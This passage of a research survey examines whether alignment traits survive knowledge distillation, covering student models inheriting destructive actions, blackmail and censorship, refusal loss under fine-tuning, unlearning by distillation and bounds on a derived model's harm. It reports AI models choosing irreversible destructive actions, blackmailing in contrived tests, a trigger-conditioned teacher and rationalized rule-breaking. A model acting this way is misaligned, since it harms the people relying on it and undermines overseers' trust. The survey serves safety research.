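Part of the increase did not come from the teacher's preference for deletion, since a student whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks also scored 16.4%. The fine-tuned teachers all wrote brief plans with about one action each, so their students learned to act at once, sometimes destructively. To remove this effect, Dang and colleagues let the agents look up information and carry out their actions over up to eight turns. They also trained a second control student, whose teacher had learned the original 150 tasks with reversible actions in place of the destructive ones. Both control students now chose a destructive action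 first about 5% of the time, close to the original model's 3.2%, while the deletion teacher's student did so 24.9% of the time. That student permanently destroyed something in 33.9% of its runs, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible-action teacher.

A language model that checked the filtered plans found only one more to remove out of 1,200, and removing it did not reduce the transfer. The plans that passed the filter contained milder actions than the control teacher's plans, so a student that only copied them should have become more cautious. The filter itself may have created a signal. It discarded 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans, depending on the run, and so removed some tasks from the data entirely. Someone reading the surviving plans one by one would not notice this signal, because it would be in what was missing. This can't be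 the whole explanation, since the preference also passed between models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the plans.

The students could still follow explicit rules. When a task forbade destruction, they nearly always complied, with destruction rates of 0% to 3% in all but one case. The training changed what they did when the instructions left the choice open.

### Why deleting examples often fails

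Researchers chose the traits in these experiments and trained or prompted the teachers to have them. Students can also inherit traits that nobody planned. Google DeepMind concluded that most safety-relevant behavior in its Gemini models came from pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, because models trained only through those stages behaved much like the released versions.

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported on three unwanted traits in Gemini 3 Flash. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong. It doubted that the year was 2026 when it summarized documents from that year. And it often resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. To find where these traits came from, the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo, an open model without these traits. They changed only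 which model had written the answers.

The student doubted the date and blackmailed when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both traits were much weaker when it was trained on Olmo's original answers or on answers from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The student's distress, however, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts and hardly depended on which model answered them.

The team then looked for the prompts responsible. Answers to about 7% of the prompts mentioned a date, and answers to about 5% involved role-play. When Gemini answered only the date prompts and Olmo answered the rest, the student still doubted the date. When Olmo's answers replaced Gemini's on only the date prompts, the doubt disappeared. Role-play prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But when the team deleted the date prompts or the role-play prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, almost nothing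 changed.

Deleting some of Gemini's answers leaves the student with no examples for those states, so its behavior there depends on what it learns from the remaining answers. Replacing those answers gives it examples of a different behavior. The difference is like that between a driving recording with no views from the edge of the road and one that shows how to steer back.

Subliminal learning probably isn't the main cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash have different starting weights. The student also blackmailed more often than its teacher and doubted the date less often, which doesn't look like simple copying. The team suggests that Gemini's readiness to play a role carried over to the blackmail test because the test resembles fiction.

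A replication with open models gave similar results for blackmail. The teacher, Gemma 4 31B, blackmailed nearly every time. Training the student, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, on Gemma's answers to 20,000 general prompts raised its blackmail rate from 4.7% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 prompts that involved role-play left the rate at 26.2%. Keeping those prompts but replacing Gemma's answers with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed lowered the rate to 8.7%.

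In the replication, distress also passed from an older Gemma model to a Qwen student. Filtering out every answer with any sign of negative emotion did not prevent this, and neither did a stricter filter that removed twice as many answers. To test whether the student was distressed because it identified itself as Gemma and acted accordingly, the experimenter removed every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma. The new student no longer identified itself as Gemma but showed just as much distress.

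A student can also have a behavior without getting it from any particular example. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a partly trained Olmo model on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including bold formatting, left-leaning answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behavior, removed the top 10% or 25%, and trained again. With several ranking methods, this usually reduced the behavior no more than removing examples at random. Even removing all bold formatting from the data did not make the student use it less. A student trained only on programming problems still gave left-leaning answers.

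Their explanation is that the model had already learned what a chatbot is like, and that almost any training on chatbot answers brings out the whole character. If so, a student may resemble its teacher because both learned that character earlier from similar text. Refusal was the exception, since it did not increase when the model trained only on programming or reasoning problems, and removing the right examples reduced it.

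Rosser and Lee also checked that their methods could work when the cause was known. A model trained on a mix of 6,000 harmful financial answers and 6,000 harmless conversations gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language-model judge then picked out 6,000 examples to remove, of which 5,837 were harmful, and the rate fell to zero. So filtering can work when a behavior comes from recognizable examples and the rest of the data doesn't encourage it. In the Gemini and Gemma data, the rest did encourage it, since one teacher had written all the remaining answers.

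### When a trait does not transfer

In July 2026, the company CTGT reported a case in which political censorship did not pass from teacher to student (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*). The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared answers to politically sensitive questions about China with answers to similar questions about other places. For example, they paired the famine of the Great Leap Forward with the famine in Soviet Ukraine. Four language models scored each answer from 0 to 100 for censorship.

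On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek scored 45.5 points higher on the Chinese topics than on the topics paired with them. The difference was 0.4 points for the original GPT-OSS-120B and −1.4 for the student. CTGT develops such models for finance, so it has an interest in the result, but it released the questions, code and models. In finance, the student did no better than a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers. This suggests that the student learned little specific to DeepSeek, even in the subject it trained on.

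Censorship did pass between model families in the open-model replication. Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about Chinese politics, answered the same 20,000 general prompts. A Llama student with 3 billion parameters denied about 1% of such facts before training on those answers and about 35% afterward. A filter for sensitive Chinese topics had removed only four examples. Adding 660 prompts about China, with honest answers from another model, to the training data lowered the rate to about 5%.

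The cases below differ in whether teacher and student had the same starting weights and in how varied the training prompts were.

| Teacher and student | Same starting weights | Training prompts | Trait | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano to itself | Yes | Lists of numbers | Liking an animal | Yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 | No | Lists of numbers | Liking an animal | No |
| Misaligned Llama-3.1-8B to the original | Yes | Broad | Harmful answers | Most of it |
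| Misaligned Llama-3.1-8B to the original | Yes | Mathematics | Harmful answers | Some |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3 Flash | No | Broad | Date confusion, blackmail | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Llama-3.2-3B | No | Broad | Censorship | Most of it |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash to GPT-OSS-120B | No | Financial reasoning | Censorship | No |

When a student and teacher start from the same weights, even data as narrow as lists of numbers can transfer a trait. The clear cases of transfer between models with different starting weights all involve broad prompts. This may be because a student from another model family can't pick up patterns specific to the teacher's weights, so it has to learn from the content and style of the answers. Answers to thousands of everyday questions reveal much more of a teacher's character than financial calculations do.

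The deletion experiment is not clearly an exception. With a narrow set of tasks, the Llama teacher also raised the rate of destructive first actions in a Qwen student, from 16.2% to 25.5%, but in one of the three runs the rate fell to 3.6%. The control experiments used only Llama students, so the rise in the Qwen student could be due to the general habit of acting immediately.

A more recent result shows that a trait can pass between model families even when the training data contains no example of the worst behavior. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (koghuashvili, November 2026) used a teacher trained to favor gambles, which sometimes reasoned its way into breaking a rule that required the safe option. Students based on Qwen, Gemma and Llama models learned to rationalize in the same way. This could happen even when the training dilemmas allowed either option,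 so no answer broke a rule. However, the preference for gambling may have been visible in those answers. If so, this would be an ordinary preference extended to a new situation, not subliminal learning.

The student's existing behavior may matter as much as the prompts. The Llama model that learned censorship had only been pretrained and had no settled way of answering questions, while GPT-OSS-120B was a finished chat model that already discussed these topics openly. But Nemotron was also a finished model and still learned to blackmail. Training GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to everyday questions would show whether its resistance came from the model or from the narrow training data.

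The student also has to be capable of the behavior. This may be why Gemma's blackmail did not pass to a pretrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, although distress did. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters also had a low blackmail rate, but it produced too much gibberish in the test for that rate to mean much.

Traits that appear only under special conditions may transfer less easily. Dang and colleagues trained a teacher to prefer deletion only when a trigger phrase was present. In three runs, the teacher chose a destructive action first in 18% to 64% of trials with the phrase and in 6% to 12% without it. Its students showed no sign of the preference, even with the phrase. This teacher had learned the habit less strongly than the one that always preferred deletion, so the trigger may not be the reason. Another possible explanation, based on the formula, is that ordinary prompts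 give the student almost nothing to copy if the teacher behaves like the original model whenever the phrase is absent.

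## Whether refusals and other safety behavior survive distillation

Refusing harmful requests is the alignment property researchers measure most often in distilled models. Distillation data from everyday tasks, like the cooking questions in the earlier example, may contain no refusals. The student usually starts as a chat model that already refuses harmful requests, so its refusals after distillation depend on whether that earlier training survives. Adding refusals to the data doesn't always make the student safer.

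### How researchers test refusal

A refusal benchmark is a list of harmful requests. The model responds to each one, and a judge, usually another language model, decides whether the response is harmful. The *attack success rate* is the percentage of requests that get a harmful response, so a lower rate is safer. Researchers use the term even when the requests are direct questions that don't try to trick the model. The rate depends heavily on the benchmark. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested the same small Llama model on three benchmarks and measured 3% on AdvBench, 12% on HarmBench and 27% on SORRY-Bench.

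A model can also have a low compliance rate because it writes nonsense. When Budathoki and colleagues altered the internal activations of a distilled Llama model, its compliance rate on 40 requests fell from 35% to 20%. But nine of its answers had become repetitive or off topic, and the judge counted those as not complying.

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score of zero on harmful requests. To catch this, a test also needs harmless requests, including some that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. *Over-refusal* is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Strauss and colleagues' whole-answer training made a student refuse nearly every harmless prompt, but it would have looked like a success if tested only on harmful ones. The refusal results below all come from harmful requests. Each study also tested ordinary tasks, which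 would expose a model that refuses everything but not one that is only too cautious.

### Ordinary instructions and the prompt template

A *prompt template* is the fixed text that software puts around a user's request before the model reads it. Chat models have a *chat template*, with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A plain template marks these turns with ordinary words such as "Instruction" and "Response".

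Budathoki and colleagues distilled three chat models into smaller ones from the same families, using about 11,400 ordinary instructions, such as asking which percussion instruments are easy to learn. Half of the loss came from reference answers in the dataset and half from the forward KL to the teacher. They trained two versions of each student, one with the chat template and one with a plain template, and tested both with the chat template. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

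| Student | SORRY-Bench: before | Plain | Chat | HarmBench: before | Plain | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |

The instructions were harmless and the same in both cases, but every student became less safe with the chat template than with the plain one. The students also learned more with the chat template. Their answers' average overlap with the reference answers scored about 29 to 30, compared with 24 to 25 for the plain template and 20 to 22 before training.

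The teacher seems to have mattered little for two of the students. Fine-tuning on the reference answers in the chat template, with no teacher, gave the Gemma model a rate of 53.2% on SORRY-Bench and the Qwen model 31.9% on HarmBench, about the same as with distillation. The Llama model did worse with a teacher, at 39.8% on HarmBench compared with 22.5% without one.

Budathoki and colleagues also gave the Llama and Gemma students a different template from their teachers for the same text, and the large safety losses disappeared. With the chat template for the student and the plain one for the teacher, the Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench was 18.3% instead of 51.4%. This result is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the student's template was the main cause of the damage. Half of the training loss still trained the student on the reference answers in the chat template, and training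 on those answers alone had produced the 53.2% rate.

The template is part of the state, so a student can lose its refusals in one template and keep them in another, as happened here. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the students with the plain template, the ones trained on it had also become much less safe. On SORRY-Bench, the Gemma student's rate rose from 19.9% to 41.0%, and the Llama student's from 35.2% to 50.6%. Training with the plain template had protected refusals mostly in the chat template.

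The study suggests training with a plain template and deploying with the chat template. This could help a company that controls how requests reach its model, but it would help less with a model whose weights are public, because anyone who runs it can choose the template. Training with half of the examples in each template helped only partly, and the Gemma student's rate on SORRY-Bench in the chat template was 38.9%.

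### When the data contains refusals

A developer could fill the gap by having the teacher respond to harmful prompts and training the student on its refusals. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They trained three chat models on its responses to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts, also in ten languages. Six of those languages were absent from the training data. The teacher gave unsafe responses to 3.1% of the test prompts. The table shows the students' rates, in percent.

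| Student | Before | All of the teacher's answers | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on a safer model's answers to harmful prompts made the Gemma and Qwen students less safe. The Llama student's small increase in unsafe answers was within the variation between training runs. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, are unlikely to explain the Gemma result, because on a sample of 300 answers GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe and people labeled 136.

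One explanation is that the student learned from borderline answers as well as refusals. Another language model classified about 57% of the teacher's answers as simple refusals and 33% as borderline, such as careful discussions of controversial history or cautious replies to a risky role-play. o1-mini could judge how far to go in these borderline answers, but a student that copies their wording may learn to engage with harmful prompts without learning where to stop.

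Training on only the simple refusals made two of the students safer than they were before training, and roughly halved the damage to the third student's safety. But that dataset was smaller and had no examples of helpful answers, so the students may have also learned to refuse harmless requests. The students got worse at mathematics with either dataset. The Llama student's score on grade-school problems fell from 70.4% to 62.6% after training on all of the answers, and to 61.5% after training on only the simple refusals.

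The same training also generalized differently to new languages. Before training, 87% of the Qwen model's answers in Swahili were unusable, meaning they were irrelevant or not natural sentences. Training reduced that share by about 10 percentage points, but the share of unsafe answers rose by about as much. The model had become better at answering in Swahili but not at refusing. The Llama model's unusable answers in Javanese fell by half, and safe answers replaced them.

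### Students of reasoning teachers

Refusals might generalize better if the student also learned the reasons for them. In *deliberative alignment*, a developer gives a reasoning model a request and the relevant safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy before it answers. The developer discards answers that a safety classifier marks as harmful. The developer then removes the policy from the remaining prompts and trains the student on the reasoning and answers, so the student has to apply the policy without seeing it.

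*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested whether safety behavior survives distillation, using seven teachers and six students. The larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training prompts, but their students were not reliably safer. Some teachers were poor at making particular students safe, even when both came from the same base model. Small teachers also damaged larger students' other abilities. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

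The students were also inconsistent. When a student gave a harmful answer to a request, it often gave safe answers to the same request in more than half of eight attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang then compared the student's next-token probabilities before and after distillation, and found that they differed less on harmful answers than on safe ones. They conclude that the harmful answers come from habits the student kept from before distillation.

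This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. Safe answers contain the kind of reasoning that training added, so they should look less like the original model's output regardless of where the harmful answers come from.

Either way, the comparison can help students resist attacks. Pathmanathan and Huang had each student write eight answers and kept the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This reduced attack success rates by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. It also lowered scores by about 8% on grade-school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge, and it requires eight answers for every request.

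### Teachers that are safe from pretraining

Later fine-tuning can also remove refusals, even if it has nothing to do with safety. Models that learn safe behavior during pretraining tend to keep it better. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a student could get this durability from such a teacher without repeating the pretraining.

The teacher was SafeLM-1.7B. Its developers had reworded risky web pages for its pretraining data and turned the most harmful ones into refusals or educational articles. The student, SmolLM2-1.7B, had ordinary pretraining. The student generated continuations of prompts from the teacher's safety data, and the teacher scored them with the reverse KL. This loss had a weight of 70%, and the other 30% came from ordinary fine-tuning on instructions and safety examples, which preserved the student's general abilities.

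Shang and colleagues tested the models on four benchmarks of harmful requests, separate from the training prompts. They then fine-tuned every model on grade-school mathematics and tested it again. The table shows average attack success rates and average scores on four tests of general ability, all in percent.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-pretrained teacher, after the usual safety training | 0.2 | 0.8 | 27.4 |
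| Student with the usual safety training only | 2.6 | 14.2 | 48.0 |
| Student distilled on-policy from an ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8 | 15.8 | 48.1 |
| Student distilled off-policy from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.3 | 15.5 | 46.5 |
| Student distilled on-policy from the safety-pretrained teacher | 0.2 | 5.2 | 48.2 |

Before the mathematics training, all the students looked safe, and the two students of the safety-pretrained teacher were almost indistinguishable. Afterward, one of those two gave harmful answers three times as often as the other. A refusal benchmark run only before this training would have missed the difference.

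The gain required both on-policy training and the special teacher, and it extended to harmful requests outside the training prompts. However, the off-policy student was trained with forward KL and the on-policy student with reverse KL, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from letting the student write the text.

The method also helped larger students from another family, Llama, though less. After the mathematics training, the 3-billion-parameter student had a rate of 11.6%, compared with 18.7% for the same model with the usual safety training. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. Llama models split text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the method first had to match groups of tokens that covered the same words. Matching tokens by position instead raised the 3-billion-parameter student's rate to 23.6%.

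The students' safety behavior was less durable than the teacher's. Shang and colleagues replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful answers, then tested the models on a different set of harmful questions. With 10% harmful examples, the distilled SmolLM2 student's rate of harmful answers was 51.0%, compared with 57.4% for the student given the usual safety training. From 20% upward, the students did about equally badly, while the teacher's rate at 20% was 23.2%.

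### One teacher for safety and another for the task

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, studied how to repair a model after someone has slipped harmful examples into its training data. They fine-tuned chat models on a useful task, such as writing database queries, mixed with 1,500 harmful answers. The resulting models did the task well but also answered about 60% of harmful requests.

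The repair starts from the damaged model and uses two teachers. The student learns to match the original chat model on harmful prompts, which that model refuses, and to match the damaged model on task prompts, because that model can do the task. Despite the method's name, the published algorithm is off-policy, because it trains only on recorded text.

In a Llama-2 model trained on database queries, the repair lowered the attack success rate from 62.1% to 2.4% and kept the model's accuracy on queries. The 700 test requests were new but came from the same dataset as the harmful training prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of generalization than Shang and colleagues' separate benchmarks.

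Guo and colleagues repaired the model using its chat template, then tested whether the repair carried over to other templates. In a plain template, the repaired model's rate rose to 19.7%, close to the original model's 18.6%, although they describe the rise as a limit of the repair. In a third template, both models had a rate of 0.9%. The student had therefore learned to behave almost exactly like its safety teacher in two templates absent from the repair, including the one where the teacher was weak.

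Repair in the other direction worked much less well. Guo and colleagues used the plain template to repair a model damaged in the chat template, and after 6,500 examples its rate in the chat template was still 26.0%, compared with 1.7% for the original model. Budathoki and colleagues also found that training in the plain template had only a limited effect on behavior in the chat template.

A damaged model used as the task teacher could pass on bad traits through harmless data. To check for this, Guo and colleagues replaced it with a teacher trained only on clean database queries. The student became better at queries but no safer. The test can't rule out some transfer, because the student itself started from the damaged model.

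### Removing a skill by distillation

The lack of examples that is a problem for refusals can be deliberate when the aim is to remove a dangerous skill. *Unlearning* methods fine-tune a model so that it no longer shows some skill, but the skill often comes back after a little more training. In 2025, a group of AI safety researchers used distillation to make the removal last.

They first showed why ordinary unlearning is fragile. They trained one small model on text that taught both a wanted and an unwanted skill, and a second model on text that taught only the wanted one. They then fine-tuned the first model to match the second's output probabilities until the two behaved almost identically. When they later taught both models the unwanted skill, the first learned it much faster, which showed that its weights had still held the skill after it disappeared from the outputs.

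In their method, a developer therefore fine-tunes a model to suppress the skill, then trains a new student with random starting weights to match that model's outputs. The student gets no examples of the skill, and its starting weights don't contain it. In the subliminal learning experiments, by contrast, the student shared its teacher's starting weights.

The researchers tested this by removing Korean while keeping English, and by removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. They then retrained the models on the removed skill for 500 steps at each of nine learning rates, and used the result from the run that recovered the most. The retraining used up to 8 million tokens for language and 2 million for arithmetic.

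With all three unlearning methods, the distilled students relearned more slowly than the models that had only suppressed the skill. Some resisted relearning nearly as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data. Even a model that had never seen multiplication or division reached 50% accuracy under this retraining, so full resistance isn't a realistic standard. One method suppressed arithmetic poorly, and its student relearned quickly because the teacher's outputs still revealed the skill.

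Training a new student from random weights takes a lot of computation. A version that needs less shrinks the suppressed model's weights and adds random noise to them, then distills until the model has recovered 95% of its performance on the abilities meant to be kept. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more distillation. With about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch, this method achieved about half the durability of training on filtered data.

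One AI safety researcher found this trade disappointing and had hoped for near-complete removal at 1% of the cost. The researcher also questioned whether the suppressed model does anything a simple classifier could not. If the model produces noise on harmful text and behaves normally elsewhere, a developer could instead train a classifier to find harmful text and skip it.

The method's developers replied that a teacher can reveal a skill even on harmless text. Suppose a developer doesn't want a student to know that a company has a data center in one city, and removes every sentence that mentions it. A remaining sentence mentions the company's data center in a second city. Where that sentence names the second city, a teacher that knows about both will also give the first a high probability, so the student will learn about it. Suppressing the knowledge in the teacher first should prevent this.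 The developers had not tested whether filtering the text with a classifier would work as well in practice.

Their own method can leak in a similar way. In an experiment with simple children's stories, they made a teacher unlearn how to tell stories about trees, but its student relearned this easily. They also tried the noise method on dangerous knowledge in a model with 2 billion parameters. It made relearning harder, but they struggled to restore the model's other abilities with the data and computation they had. The only attack they tested was retraining.

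Shang and colleagues instead used a student that already had the dangerous knowledge, and a teacher whose developers had removed hazardous biology from its pretraining data. The student scored 31.3% on a test of hazardous biology after distillation and 32.0% after further training on mathematics, while a conventionally unlearned version went from 28.1% to 36.3%. But the mathematics training wasn't meant to restore biology. The 2025 experiments suggest that a student that began with the knowledge might recover it quickly if retrained on biology, even if its outputs closely matched the teacher's.

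### Copying capability without safeguards

AI companies also worry about outsiders training models on their outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) presents this as a safety issue. According to the Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026), OpenAI argues that the copy gains the original's abilities but loses its safeguards, so it may help with malicious software or weapons when the original would refuse. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* made a similar argument in October 2026.

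OpenAI supports the argument with an experiment on capability. It trained copies of the same student on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive security, some with the teacher's exact reasoning and others with summaries of it. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the students given the exact reasoning scored higher on cybersecurity benchmarks after fine-tuning and a small amount of reinforcement learning.

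This is evidence that detailed reasoning passes on more skill than a summary does. A cybersecurity score doesn't measure whether the student refuses harmful requests, so it isn't evidence that safeguards are lost. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to stop others from copying its models.

The argument is still plausible. Someone who collects only useful answers about programming gets few refusals to train on, and a student can't acquire the classifiers that screen requests by copying answers, because they are separate software. Budathoki and colleagues found that harmless training can also weaken refusals a student already has. But the size of the loss varied widely with the model and the template, and their student models were small. Measuring the loss from copying a frontier model would require testing the student's refusals before and after training on that model's outputs.

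## What it takes to carry alignment from an overseen model to a derived one

Suppose a developer is satisfied that an overseen model never gives dangerous help, and trains a cheaper model to imitate it. The log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues limits how often the derived model can give such help on prompts like those in the training data, but not on other prompts. Researchers have proposed several ways to handle those other prompts, and to handle teachers that may be less safe than they seem.

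### How much harm a faithful copy can do

Let $B$ be the set of rollouts in which a policy does something harmful. If the teacher never produces one, these rollouts add their full probability under the student to the squared Hellinger distance, as departures from a deterministic teacher did earlier, so

$$P^{\hat\pi}(B)\;\le\;D_H^2\big(P^{\hat\pi},P^{\pi^*}\big)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

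The teacher may choose its words at random, as language models do, as long as none of its answers is harmful. With $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)=1{,}000$ and a million rollouts from the teacher, the limit is 0.002. (Some textbooks put a factor of ½ in the definition of the squared distance. Foster and colleagues leave it out.)

The figure of 1,000 is only for illustration and is far too small for a large language model. Even with that figure, the limit of 0.002 is high for a product that many people use, because it would allow 2,000 harmful rollouts in every million. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take two billion rollouts from the teacher.

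The calculation also needs a teacher that never does harm. If the teacher does harm with probability $q$, the limit becomes

$$P^{\hat\pi}(B)\;\le\;\big(\sqrt q+D_H\big)^2 .$$

For $q=0.0001$ and $D_H^2=0.002$, the limit for the student is about 0.003. A flaw of one in 10,000 in the teacher raises that limit by about 0.001, ten times as much.

The 0.002 limit assumes that users send the same mixture of prompts as the training data. If some prompts are up to 100 times as common in deployment as in training, harm on those prompts can count 100 times as much, and the limit rises to 0.2. If users send prompts that never appeared in training, no multiplier is large enough, and there is no limit. Even when the mixture is the same, a student could stay within the 0.002 limit while always giving dangerous help on one prompt in 500, so the limit doesn't protect against a user who searches for those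 prompts.

The robotics paper *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) defines a policy as having an *execution guarantee* from a set of states if it achieves its highest attainable success rate whenever it starts in that set. At a minimum, the set would include the states in the demonstrations, and it is usually larger. For an alignment property, a guarantee is doubtful even in the demonstrated states, because the highest attainable success rate may still leave some harmful failures, and Stanton and colleagues found students that disagreed with their teachers even on the training images.

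### What testing the student adds

A developer can also test the derived model directly. Suppose it completes 10,000 test rollouts without doing anything harmful. If its true rate of harm were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$, which drops below 5% once $p$ exceeds about 0.0003. So 0.0003 is a 95% upper limit on the rate of harm.

That limit is better than the 0.002 above, takes a hundredth of the rollouts, and holds even if the student can't copy the teacher. But someone must be able to recognize harm in a rollout, and the test prompts must resemble the ones users will send.

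A developer who tests only the overseen teacher learns much less about the derived student than one who tests the student directly. After 10,000 clean rollouts, the teacher's own rate could still be as high as 0.0003. The formula for an imperfect teacher then gives a limit of about 0.0039 for the student, thirteen times the limit from the same number of clean rollouts of the student.

Neither kind of test is much help with rare situations. If a situation arises once in a million rollouts, its chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 tests is

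$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000}\approx 0.01 .$$

A student that does harm every time it meets this situation will pass 99% of such tests. Testers would need about three million rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once. A model that completes ten million rollouts a day would meet it about ten times a day.

Testers can do far better if they know what to look for. By writing prompts that make the situation 1,000 times as common, they could expect to see it about ten times in 10,000 rollouts. But they would first have to think of the situation, which the developer who chose the training prompts may have failed to do.

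### Ten generations of copies

Some plans for safe AI depend on passing alignment from teacher to student many times. The best known is *iterated distillation and amplification*, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026) looks back at the argument that motivated this kind of work. In 2016, Christiano thought people might build artificial general intelligence without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He didn't think anyone would know how to align such a system, so he wanted researchers to study that case in advance.

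The plan starts with a person and a model that has learned to imitate the person's answers to simple questions. Suppose the person has to decide whether a large program is safe to run. The person splits the job into smaller questions, such as what each file does and which files exchange data, gives each question to a copy of the model, and combines the answers. In this step, called amplification, the person and the copies together are slower than a single copy but can answer harder questions.

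In the distillation step, a new model learns to give the group's answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, forming a more capable group, and the cycle repeats. Christiano hoped to end up with a model far more capable than the person, although every teacher would be a person with well-behaved helpers. The plan works only if a group of aligned helpers acts in an aligned way, and if each new model preserves that alignment when it copies the group.

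To see what repetition can do to the second requirement, leave out amplification and let each student become the next teacher. The first teacher never does harm, and each student is within a squared Hellinger distance of 0.002 of its teacher. One might expect the limit after ten generations to be ten times 0.002, or 0.02. But it is the distance that adds up along the chain, not its square. After $k$ generations the limit is

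$$\big(k\sqrt{0.002}\big)^2=0.002\,k^2 ,$$

which is 0.008 after two generations, 0.05 after five and 0.2 after ten. The later students have teachers that already do some harm, so the formula for an imperfect teacher applies to them. This isn't just a loose calculation. If every generation errs in the same direction, the tenth student can actually reach about 0.19. Unrelated errors would bring the limit closer to 0.02.

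Amplification can raise or lower the rate of harm. If a group consults 100 copies of the first student and one harmful answer is enough to spoil the result, the group's rate of harm could be as high as 0.2 before the second student is trained.

Christiano proposed having the group check itself, which he called *reliability amplification*. In the simplest version, the copies vote. If each of three copies fails independently with probability 0.002, the chance that at least two fail is about 0.000012. But copies of one model have the same weights, and so many of the same weaknesses. If they all fail on the same 0.2% of prompts, voting doesn't help. For that problem, he suggested dividing tasks so finely that no copy sees enough of a harmful input to be affected by it, and using adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make the model fail and trains it on them.

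He also wanted the person and the current helpers to keep judging the new model's work, and to go on correcting it after people had started to use it. As in DAgger, states that the first round of training missed would enter the data once the model reached them. If the overseers caught every harmful rollout before the next model learned from it, each generation would start with a clean teacher, and the limit would stay at 0.002 however long the chain was.

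That condition is hard to meet, because the overseers' helpers are copies of a model that may have the fault they are looking for. Correction also comes too late if the first mistake does permanent damage.

### Students that ask when they are unsure

A student could avoid the first mistake if it knew when to ask the teacher. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed an imitator that has no separate training phase and, at each step, either acts or hands the decision to the teacher. Earlier theory had assumed that the environment restarts, as when a driving student gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues wanted guarantees that hold when the environment never restarts.

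The student begins with a list of candidate policies that the teacher might be following, each with a prior weight. Whenever the teacher acts, the student uses Bayes' rule to raise the weights of candidates that predicted the action well. Then, in state $s$, it chooses as follows:

1. Rank the candidates by weight. Keep each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Call this set $\Pi_\alpha$.
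2. For each action, take the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives it:
$$p(a\mid s)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi_\alpha}\pi(a\mid s).$$
3. Take action $a$ with probability $p(a\mid s)$. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the student asks the teacher with the probability left over.

Suppose two models of a driver are still plausible at a yellow light. One brakes 90% of the time and drives on 10% of the time, and the other does each half the time. The student takes each action with the lowest probability that either model gives it, so it brakes 50% of the time, drives on 10% of the time and asks the remaining 40% of the time.

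When the student that has seen only cooking questions receives a dangerous request, candidates that refuse and candidates that comply fit the data equally well. Each response has probability zero under at least one candidate, so the student does neither and asks. As long as the teacher's true policy is in the set, the student never takes an action on its own that the teacher would never take. This guarantee, which has no counterpart in the log-loss theorem, holds in every state, including new ones.

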